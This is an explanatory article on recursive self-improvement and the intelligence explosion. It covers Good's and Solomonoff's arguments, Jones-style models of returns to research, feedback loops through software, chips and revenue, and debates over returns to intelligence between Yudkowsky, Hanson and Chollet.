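# Recursive self-improvement, returns to intelligence and the pace of technological progress

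## The argument for an intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of very rapid progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and each improvement brings the next one sooner. It would be driven by recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such feedback, reports that AI has already found more efficient ways to multiply matrices, improved the procedures that train neural networks and helped to write the code of new AI systems. The study uses the term "recursive self-improvement" whether humans do almost all of the research or none of it, and whether progress accelerates or the gains soon shrink. In this broad sense, recursive self-improvement is already happening. The open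 question is whether it can make progress accelerate by itself, and if so, how fast and for how long.

### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

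Good's argument is nearly true by definition up to the word "unquestionably". A machine that beats every human at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) fills in a small step that Good skipped: if humans designed this machine, a better designer than any human should be able to design a better machine.

Good's premise that a machine can design a better machine covers only a single round of improvement. An explosion requires many rounds, with gains that do not dwindle from one round to the next. Chalmers gives an example of dwindling gains, in which a 10% increase in intelligence leads to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, halving each time. Every machine in that series designs a better one, as Good's premise requires, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. If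 the gain held at 10% instead, fifty generations would multiply intelligence by about 117. The growth must also be fast. Few people would call it an explosion if each generation took ten years and all fifty took five centuries.

Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that whenever designers become more intelligent, they become better at designing intelligent systems to a matching degree. He considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument and the most promising place to resist the argument. Intelligence might have a ceiling, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be correspondingly better designers. But the thesis only has to hold for enough generations to produce machines far beyond human ability.

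Whether a series of machines satisfies the thesis can also depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. For example, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

Good based his confidence mostly on guesses about cost. In an earlier version of the argument, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby would cost many times more, but a "further small percentage increase in cost" would then be enough to match the baby Newton. People could then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. By 1965 he guessed that doubling the cost of a machine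 of ordinary human ability could make it ultraintelligent. Both guesses amount to the claim that extra intelligence is cheap near the human level, which a sceptic would question.

In his 1962 essay, Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it unlikely. An editor's note at the end of the essay adds that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. Good also used "explosive" in a modest sense, to mean "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which does not require anything to become infinite.

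### Researchers who run on the chips they improve

Good guessed in 1962 that all this would happen in 1978, but he did not work out how long each round of improvement would take. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of machine learning, did this in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), starting from the steady fall in the price of computing. His argument is best known in a simplified form, which Chalmers quotes from a 1996 article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

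Suppose that two years of work by chip researchers doubles the speed of computers. Now replace the researchers with AI programs of equal ability that run on those computers. The first doubling still takes two years. After it, the programs think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on:

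2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum never exceeds four, however many terms it has, so infinitely many doublings fit in before the end of the fourth year, and computing speed passes every finite level by then. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, which means only that the curve becomes vertical at a definite date.

Solomonoff's own version works through the number of researchers rather than their speed. He let *c* stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with *c* = 1 at the start. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*, also 1 at the start, and *R* is the yearly spending on AI researchers. Two equations connect them:

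d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

In the first equation, the community grows each year by the number of artificial researchers the budget buys. In the second, the growth rate of computing power per dollar is proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff chose the constant *A* so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years. Once there are as many artificial researchers as human ones, the halving time drops to two years. The same budget then buys even more researchers, which shortens the halving time further.

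The result depends surprisingly little on spending, mainly because the price of research capacity keeps falling. If one year's budget would buy, at the starting price, as much research capacity as the whole human community has, Solomonoff's infinity arrives after about 4.6 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21.5 years, which is less than five times as long.

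The simplified example and Solomonoff's equations share a set of assumptions:

- AI can do the whole of the research, to at least a human standard.
- Research does not get harder. The tenth doubling takes as much work as the first.
- Twice as much research effort gives twice the speed of progress, with nothing lost to duplicated work.
- No step takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Experiments and the refitting of factories speed up along with the thinking.
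- Progress needs no growing supply of capital. Solomonoff holds yearly spending constant, and the simplified version leaves money out altogether.
- The technology does not run out of room to improve.

### Kinds of growth

"Accelerating" progress can mean quite different things, which the table below illustrates with numbers. Each column starts at 1 and doubles in the first two years.

| Years | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential, no singularity | Simplified Solomonoff example |
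|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | infinite |
| 6 | 4 | 8 | 64 | – |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 | – |

Linear growth adds the same amount every two years. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, here 2. In the fourth column the factor itself grows, from 2 in the first two years to 4, then 8, then 16. The growth rate rises without limit, but the quantity is finite on every date. Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that a singularity is approaching. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes this criticism of much of the recent economic modelling. A singularity also requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero, as it does in Solomonoff's example.

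After three years, the values in the columns still range only from 2.5 to 4. Anyone trying to recognise an explosion early from rough measurements of AI capability has to tell such curves apart while they are close together.

### Four things that "recursive self-improvement" can mean

People often use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several claims at once. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them. The weakest is that a feedback loop exists, in which a system's output today becomes an input to it tomorrow. Most technologies have loops like this. Engineers have used computers to design computers for decades without an intelligence explosion.

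Full automation of research is a stronger claim, which means that AI does all the work that human researchers used to do. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from AI being able to do the work at equal quality and cost, because companies might still employ people due to regulation or slow adoption.

Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps getting faster through its own feedback while outside inputs, such as human staff and chips, stay fixed. If a company instead doubles its computing budget every year and its models improve at a rising rate, the acceleration may come from the growing budget rather than from feedback.

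The most extreme case is a finite-time singularity. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for this case. Their definition is narrower than both Good's and the usual one, which is very rapid progress driven by self-sustaining acceleration.

Full automation does not guarantee acceleration. If a laboratory handed all its research to AI, the work might go ten times as fast, which would be dramatic and possibly dangerous. But the pace would then fall if each improvement were harder to find than the last and better AI did not make up the difference. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck in the loop could prevent the explosion he thought unquestionable. Even if acceleration begins, it may not last, because the strength of the feedback can change as the technology advances.

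### Three routes from better AI to better AI

Solomonoff wrote about cheaper computers, while most current discussion is about better programs. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three possible feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025).

One feedback loop is in software, where AI improves the algorithms that train AI models, the data they learn from, and the methods for getting more out of a model after its main training. The biggest delay is training a new model, which Forethought estimated took about three months for a leading system in 2025.

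In another feedback loop, AI improves chip technology by taking over research and design at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which builds the machines that print their circuits. The same number of factories then produces better chips, but it takes many months to introduce a new technique in a factory and produce a useful stock of chips.

In the remaining loop, AI and robots build and operate more semiconductor factories (fabs) and take over the chip supply chain, down to mining raw materials. More chips allow more and better AI, which can design better robots, though a new fab takes years to build.

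Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip engineering, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. In chip engineering, much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside specialised firms, and testing an idea requires making something physical. Chip production also requires capable robots.

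The loops add to one another, so if the software loop failed to sustain acceleration, the chip loop might still do so. Progress in both can be measured as effective compute, which is the amount of computing multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. By this measure, an algorithm that needs half the computing for the same result is equivalent to twice as many chips.

### Where the curve must bend

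Hardly anyone who builds these models believes that the infinity is real, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses doubt that any researcher in the field does. Solomonoff remarked that infinities in science usually mean that the equations are breaking down. He still thought it very likely that the scientific community, machines included, could grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years his middle scenario allowed. Chalmers also concedes that doubling cannot continue forever, because energy is finite. Researchers usually expect growth to follow some form of S-curve, steep in the middle and flat at the top.

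A ceiling on computer speed does not by itself make the explosion less sudden. If computers in the simplified Solomonoff example can never become more than about a thousand times faster, the series stops after ten doublings, a day and a half before the four-year mark. Until then, the speedup is the same as it would be with no ceiling. But a ceiling at twice the starting speed would end the process after one ordinary two-year improvement.

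Forethought very roughly estimates that effective compute could grow a trillionfold from better software, a millionfold from better chip technology and a hundred-thousandfold from greater chip production using energy captured on Earth before reaching the limits. The usual distinction between a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff", as described on the discussion site LessWrong, depends only on how quickly AI reaches physical limits, with a hard takeoff reaching them sooner.

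## The equation behind the models and the assumption that decides its result

Solomonoff assumed that every doubling of computing power takes the same amount of work, and that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Most current models of an intelligence explosion drop both assumptions. They start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed for ordinary technological progress and replace the human researchers with AI. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on which of two numbers in the equation is larger.

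### How fast research gets harder

In the early 1990s many models of economic growth had what economists call "scale effects": a country that doubled its research workforce would grow faster for good. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the history of industrialised economies contradicted this. He proposed a modified model, whose central equation recent papers on AI write as follows:

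d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

- *A* is the level of technology. For AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new algorithm needs half as much computing, *A* doubles. (Solomonoff used the same letter for an unrelated constant.)
- d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which *A* improves.
- *L* is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each one is.
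- λ (lambda) is the duplication parameter. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers work twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they work only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.
- β (beta) is the difficulty parameter, which measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the technology advances.

The role of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by *A*, which turns the speed of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

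growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of *A* divides the growth rate by 2^β. If β is 1, the growth rate halves, so the next doubling takes twice as long. If β is 0, research never gets harder, and the same researchers keep up the same percentage growth forever. The simplified Solomonoff example, in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before, is the special case where λ is 1, β is 0 and the researchers run on the computers they improve.

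When β is above zero, steady growth requires a growing workforce. The boost from extra researchers has to cancel the drag from harder problems:

λ × growth rate of *L* = β × growth rate of *A*

Rearranging this shows that *A* grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce. This ratio is the returns to research, *r*. If *r* is 2 and the workforce doubles every ten years, the technology doubles twice every ten years. A single burst of hiring raises the growth rate only temporarily, although it leaves the technology more advanced than it would otherwise have been. This is why long-run growth in Jones's model depends on factors outside the model, such as population growth.

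Cunningham and colleagues note that research has become much harder in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which in this notation means β is well above zero. If people did all the research and their number stopped growing, progress in those industries would slow.

### Putting AI in the researchers' place

A better steel mill does not produce more metallurgists. Better AI software, however, can produce more AI researchers, because the same chips can then run more copies. Suppose AI can do all the work of AI research, and let *C* be the amount of computing that runs these AI researchers. Their number, in suitable units, is

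*L* = *C* × *A*

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by *A* gives

growth rate of *A* = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

Each doubling of *A* now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are twice as many researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining problems are harder. With compute fixed, the growth rate therefore rises only if λ exceeds β, which is the same as *r* exceeding 1.

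Neither the number of chips nor the jump in speed when AI first takes over from people affects this threshold. If λ is 1, with ten times as many chips every doubling takes a tenth of the time, but each doubling still takes longer than the one before if *r* is below 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress continues, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last.

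Now suppose that the number of papers needed rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, about 1.1 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Research gets harder in this version too, so diminishing returns to AI research don't by themselves rule out an explosion. To rule it out, returns must diminish fast enough that the work needed more than doubles each time the number of researchers doubles.

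### Three values of *r*

In the model with AI researchers and fixed compute, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases, all with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 30 days.

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β | 1.43 | 1 | 0.67 |
| First doubling | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 40 days | 30 days | 24 days |
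| Third | 54 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Fourth | 73 days | 30 days | 15 days |
| Fifth | 98 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Sixth | 132 days | 30 days | 9 days |
| Growth in *A* over the first year | 47-fold | 4,600-fold | infinite on day 145 |

An *r* below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but the first year could still be dangerous. When *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35% longer than the last, yet software would become 47 times as efficient in the first year and about four times as efficient again in the second. A nearly identical calculation gives growth of around 30-fold in a bit under a year, which Forethought says is perhaps similar to the yearly improvement in leading AI systems in 2025, including gains from more and better chips. The modelled growth would also start from systems that could already do all of AI research.

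When *r* is 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the last, so the doubling time halves every three doublings. The doubling times add up to 145 days. As with Solomonoff's infinity, something would stop the process before then, but the model can't be used to predict what or when.

The middle case requires an exact balance, which seems unlikely to occur by chance. Forethought suggests that people might keep progress near this balance by putting up barriers when progress feels too fast and removing them when it feels too slow, much as governments tightened and relaxed COVID restrictions.

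*r* alone determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates also depends on the duplication parameter, λ. If *r* is still 1.5 but λ is 0.5 and β is 0.33, each doubling takes 89% as long as the last, and the model reaches infinity after about 275 days instead of 145.

Small differences in *r* matter most near the threshold. Consider two cases that both have λ equal to 1 and a first doubling of 30 days, but *r* is 0.95 in the first and 1.05 in the second. After 100 days, software is 9.2 times as efficient in the first case and 11.1 times as efficient in the second, a gap that a rough measurement could easily miss. After a year, the figures are about 1,200 and 38,000. On day 924, efficiency reaches infinity in the second case. In the first, software is by then about two million times as efficient as at the start, but each doubling takes 64 days and growth is still slowing.

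Nobody can estimate *r* to within 0.05. For example, Forethought cites a range of 0.8 to 2.4 for image-recognition software, from the research group Epoch AI. That range covers everything from a gradual slowdown to an explosion much faster than the one in the table.

### Adding up the feedback loops

The threshold of *r* = 1 depends on the strong simplification that AI labour is the only input to research. Cunningham and colleagues derive a more general condition that allows research to have other inputs and AI to improve through several feedback loops at once.

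Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If 1% more researchers speed up progress by 0.5%, the elasticity is 0.5. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities of all its links, and the strength of the whole system is the sum of the strengths of the loops that lead from *A* back to the speed at which *A* improves. If the total is above 1, a 1% rise in *A* raises its speed of improvement by more than 1%, so its percentage growth rate goes up, while a total below 1 means the growth rate goes down.

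The basic version has two loops. In one, today's algorithms directly make further improvements easier or harder to find. The other runs through the AI itself, since better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI is better at finding algorithms:

(direct effect of efficiency on the speed of improvement) + (effect of efficiency on AI capability) × (effect of AI capability on the speed of improvement) > 1

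For example, suppose a 1% gain in efficiency directly makes further progress 0.2% faster and also raises AI capability by 2%, and each 1% gain in capability makes progress 0.3% faster. The total is 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.8, which is below 1, so growth slows down. If each 1% gain in capability instead made progress 0.5% faster, the total would be 1.2 and growth would speed up. In the simple model, the direct effect is likewise 1 − β and the loop through AI labour adds 1 × λ, so the total exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β.

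Multiplying the links gives the same result whatever scale is used for AI capability, which is useful because nobody agrees on one. If a new scale doubles the measured effect of efficiency on capability, it also halves the measured effect of capability on research, so the product stays the same.

Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition so that it contains *r*:

*r* × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on AI capability) > 1

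Research effort means everything that goes into research, including human researchers and the computing for experiments. In the simple model, the last two terms multiply to 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which makes up all of the research effort. If a 1% gain in efficiency adds only 0.5% to research effort, because the experiments still need as many chips as before, *r* has to exceed 2 for an explosion. So an estimate of *r* above 1, taken from the history of human research, is not enough to predict an explosion, because the other two terms matter just as much. Cunningham and colleagues consider the effect of AI capability on research effort the hardest of the three terms to measure. In their rough calibration for 2026, the product of the three is still below 1 but appears to be rising.

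Feedback loops that are each too weak to reach the threshold of 1 can reach it together. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat the efficiency of training AI separately from the efficiency of running it. Capable AI can find cheaper ways to run AI, the savings pay for more AI researchers, and these researchers improve the training of the next model. This loop adds to the total even if the training loop falls short of 1.

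*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a "reproduction number", similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number is the boost that an improvement in AI gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. When it is above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If capability is the logarithm of *A* and the parameters are constant, the number equals λ/β, or *r*.

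In a version of the model with several companies, an advance at one also helps the others, for instance through published research or shared tools. Suppose two similar companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's. Neither could sustain acceleration alone, but the combined figure is 1.1. A company that looked only at its own research could therefore correctly conclude that its internal loop was too weak to sustain acceleration, while the industry as a whole was accelerating.

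Burtsev also warns against inferring the reproduction number from the pace of progress. More staff and more chips make AI improve faster, but they also mean that researchers reach the harder problems sooner, so the number can stay the same. AI could progress very rapidly while the number is below 1, or the number could pass 1 some time before anyone noticed an acceleration.

### Revenue that buys more chips

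So far the supply of chips has been treated as fixed. In practice, better AI earns more money, which AI companies can spend on chips to run more AI researchers and train more capable models. The supply of chips then becomes part of the loop rather than an outside input.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic loop with a network of research sectors, such as software and hardware, in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive in their model if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress reached a singularity within six years with software research fully automated and other sectors only 5% automated.

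A stripped-down example shows how much an economic loop can lower the threshold. Let the growth rate of effective compute, which is *C* × *A*, be *G*. Suppose that a company always invests the same share of its revenue in chips, and that revenue rises by η% (eta) for every 1% rise in effective compute. For growth to be steady, three things have to be true:

growth rate of *A* = *r* × *G*

growth rate of *C* = η × *G*

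*G* = growth rate of *A* + growth rate of *C*

The first line is Jones's result, with effective compute as the research workforce. In the second, the stock of chips grows in line with the revenue that pays for them. Substituting both into the third gives *G* = (*r* + η) × *G*, which holds only if *r* + η equals 1. If the sum is larger, growth accelerates.

With an *r* of 0.7, software progress on its own would slow down as in the table. But the company could still accelerate if η exceeded 0.3, meaning that doubling effective compute raised revenue by more than about 23%. If η were above 1, the company could accelerate by buying chips even if its algorithms never improved.

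Cunningham and colleagues derive a fuller version of this condition, which also includes the data that revenue can buy and distinguishes between chips used for training, experiments and running AI researchers. It needs five more elasticities than the version without money, and they find little direct evidence on how much a gain in capability adds to economic output. AI companies also fund most of their spending with outside investment, not revenue, so rapid purchases of chips might reflect investors' hopes rather than a loop that already pays for itself.

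The loop is also likely to be weaker for the whole industry than for one company. A single company can usually buy more chips without much effect on their price, but if all AI companies double their orders at once, they bid up prices until manufacturers can expand production. That expansion takes time, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the loop in software.

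The economic loop also depends on AI improving at work that customers pay for. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets much better at optimising algorithms and at other easily checked tasks, while a lack of data limits its broader abilities. Algorithms would then improve faster and faster with little effect on revenue, so the software loop would have to sustain itself with few extra chips.

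Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the software loop about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself, the chip technology loop about 65% and the chip production loop about 80%. It gives higher odds for all three working together. These figures are judgements based on qualitative arguments, but the higher odds for the combination follow from the mathematics, because each extra loop can only add to the total.

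### What a measurement today can establish

All the worked examples so far assume that λ, β and the other elasticities stay constant while AI improves by a factor of thousands or millions. Economists often choose equations with constant elasticities because they are easy to solve and cover many kinds of growth. It is unclear whether AI research will follow such an equation over so wide a range.

One reason for doubt is that AI may speed up only some parts of the research. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each initially uses half of the computing, making that one ten times as efficient reduces the total computing needed from 100 units to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient reduces the total only to 50.5. A 1% improvement in that algorithm raises overall efficiency by about 0.5% at the start, but by only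 about 0.01% once the algorithm is a hundred times as efficient. The loop might have been strong enough for acceleration at first, but it produces only a "growth spurt", as they call it, which ends unless AI learns to improve the other algorithm too.

An algorithm may also be close to the limit of how much it can improve. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Burtsev models a similar limit for a whole research approach. In this model, problems get harder as AI nears the limit, and the reproduction number eventually falls towards zero. A new approach could move the limit and start the process again.

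The feedback can also get stronger as *A* grows. Suppose that the speed of improvement is √*A* + *A*²/1,000,000. When *A* is 100, the first term is a thousand times as large as the second, and the elasticity is about 0.5. Anyone who measured the elasticity at that point would expect progress to fizzle out. But once *A* passes 10,000, the second term is larger, and *A* reaches infinity in finite time. Real AI research could follow a similar path if AI gave researchers little help at first and much more once it could work alone.

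*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, generalises this point by letting the speed of improvement be any function of *A*, not just a power of *A*. Each small increase in *A* takes a time equal to its size divided by the current speed. If these times add up to a finite number as *A* goes to infinity, there is a finite-time singularity. Whether they do depends on how the function behaves at arbitrarily large values of *A*, which no measurement over a limited range can reveal.

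Ord's example of growth between an exponential and a singularity is

d*A*/d*t* = *A* × log *A*

Here the growth rate is log *A*, which rises without limit, so *A* eventually overtakes every exponential. If *A* starts at 2, it squares over each equal period of time, growing to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Because every squaring takes the same time, *A* never reaches infinity. Multiplying the growth rate by log *A* once more would produce a singularity.

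Ord suggests that this growth could occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Ord concedes that the case is narrow, since duplicated work or harder problems could easily prevent it. It is therefore weak as a forecast, but it shows that even perfect knowledge of today's elasticity would not be enough to predict the outcome.

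The elasticity of *A* × log *A* is 1 + 1/log *A*, which is always above 1 and equals 1.1 when *A* is about 22,000. The function *A*^1.1, which leads to a singularity, has an elasticity of 1.1 at every value of *A*. A researcher who measured both processes when *A* was about 22,000 would get the same elasticity. By the time *A* had tripled, the elasticity of *A* × log *A* would have fallen to about 1.09, a change far too small to detect with current data on AI research.

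Ord therefore treats an elasticity above 1 as only limited evidence for an explosion, and recommends also tracking how the elasticity changes and how fast each round of improvement can become. Cunningham and colleagues ask the more modest question of whether growth would be speeding up now if outside inputs stayed fixed. A local measurement is enough to answer that question, which is probably the more useful one for the next year or two.

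In *L* = *C* × *A*, software progress also increases only the number of AI researchers, not their ability. Ord calls this "a labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Forethought tries to include such gains by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's total cognitive output as doubling efficiency would. Applying that rule requires knowing how many ordinary researchers it would take to match a much more intelligent one.

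## What greater intelligence adds to research

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion was about more capable researchers, while most formal models only add more researchers of the same ability. Those models leave out the returns to intelligence, meaning how much more research a more capable mind produces with the same other inputs.

More researchers may not make up for less ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If only the total amount of research labour mattered, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible.

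Economists still have a practical reason to count workers. Many fields have doubled their staff, so there are data on the effects. There are no comparable data on greater intelligence, because no field has doubled the size of its researchers' brains.

### More tasks, and more work from each chip

Tadepalli's model splits AI progress into capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of research a given quantity of computing yields on those tasks. Research needs every kind of task. Tadepalli assumes that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is below 1, so a shortage of one kind of work holds back the rest. For example, a laboratory with unlimited code still needs someone to choose the experiments.

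Suppose a laboratory employs 100 people and has enough chips to run AI labour equivalent to 900 more people. The table applies Tadepalli's formula with an elasticity of 0.5. It shows the laboratory's total research output, measured as the number of human researchers who would produce the same output by doing every task themselves.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 900 people | AI labour worth 9,000 people |
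|---|---|---|
| 50% | 360 | 396 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 5,260 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 |

In the top row, ten times as much AI labour raises output by only 10%, because people still have to do half the tasks. Even infinite AI labour could not raise output above 400. In the middle column, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the people and chips are already in full use and the same chips have to cover more tasks.

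In this model, capability gains alone cannot sustain acceleration, as the middle column shows. The laboratory never has more than 1,000 researchers' worth of labour, however many tasks AI learns to do. A fixed workforce slows down as problems get harder, which also happens in Jones's equation. Efficiency gains enlarge the workforce, as population growth does for human researchers.

For Tadepalli, progress therefore accelerates if and only if two returns both exceed 1. The efficiency return is the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of research effort. The capability return is the number of times the ceiling set by human-only tasks (400 in the example) doubles for the same increase in effort.

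The result depends partly on how Tadepalli separates the two quantities. An AI that writes better code with the same amount of computation counts as more efficient, because in the model one excellent piece of work equals several adequate ones. Tadepalli acknowledges that the problem with Radford and the students therefore recurs within each task. A much better mind might well improve both quantities at once.

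Tadepalli uses recent data to estimate an efficiency return of 1.07 and a capability return of 3.45. The capability figure relies on time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take people. Since 2023, the horizon of leading models has doubled about every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people.

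Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this share as a probability. Efficiency was the smaller return in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust finding. But the capability estimate assumes that long tasks are hard because they are long. Some research takes a month because it requires judgement about questions with no clear answer, and an AI that can finish a month-long programming job may still be unable to do that research.

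### Evidence from human evolution

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that better minds are worth far more than additional ones. It informally ranks the quality of minds' thinking first, their size and speed second, and their number last. A hundred people usually cannot do in one year what ten people do in ten. A fast processor can imitate several slow ones working in parallel, but the reverse is not always possible. No number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output.

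Yudkowsky aimed this argument partly at the economist Robin Hanson, who had modelled an economy of copied human minds. Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean the factor is negligible. He also preferred concepts that had already proved useful on familiar problems, while Yudkowsky thought that familiar trends would stop holding once the minds behind them changed.

Yudkowsky's main evidence comes from natural selection, which improved the brains of human ancestors through small random changes. Evolution took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like ancestor, to *Homo erectus*, and only 1.8 million more to reach modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, progress should have slowed sharply instead.

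Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use roughly 20% of the body's energy. When a brain's methods improve, a smaller brain can do the same thinking. If extra thinking had been of little use, such improvements would have led to smaller brains that used less energy. Human brains grew instead, which suggests that better methods made additional brain tissue more valuable. Human intelligence also required only a fourfold increase in brain size, rather than a hundredfold one.

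One objection is that selection for intelligence may have become much stronger over time, because later ancestors competed more with their brains. Yudkowsky grants this, but argues that the value of each improvement still can't have fallen very far. A mutation that raises reproductive success by a fraction *s* has about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of *N* individuals, and takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, the chance is 6% and the time is 875 generations. Reducing the advantage to 0.03% lowers the chance to 0.06% and lengthens the time to 87,500 generations. At 25 years per generation, that is about 2.2 million years, which is longer than the time since *Homo erectus* appeared.

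This calculation sets a minimum for the gains in offspring, not for the gains in intelligence. If people strongly preferred the cleverest available mate, a tiny intellectual advantage could have brought a large reproductive one. Yudkowsky concedes that this possibility weakens the argument. The fossils also date the steps without measuring how much intelligence increased at each one.

The evolutionary record ends at the human level, but Yudkowsky sees no reason for improvement to suddenly become harder there. He notes that human brains are poor at some simple work, such as multiplying two three-digit numbers. The evidence makes it hard to believe that returns to intelligence were always tiny. But it does not quantify the returns for AI research, and Yudkowsky admits that brain size reveals very little about the exact returns.

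### Brains and their surroundings

Part of the human advantage over chimpanzees comes from knowledge that people pass on. This is central to the AI researcher François Chollet's argument in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). A gifted person born ten thousand years ago had no books, no science and few intellectual challenges. Today, people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain power or solve famous problems in proportion to their scores. Chollet concluded that people's surroundings now limit them more than their brains do. He also argued that because it takes a whole civilisation to build a superhuman AI, that AI could not build its successor alone, just as one person could not.

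In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that the differences between humans reveal little about minds that are much larger, faster or differently built, because all humans have nearly the same brain design. He compared judging such minds by human examples to concluding from the cleverest chimpanzees that no human could reach the Moon. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned over centuries.

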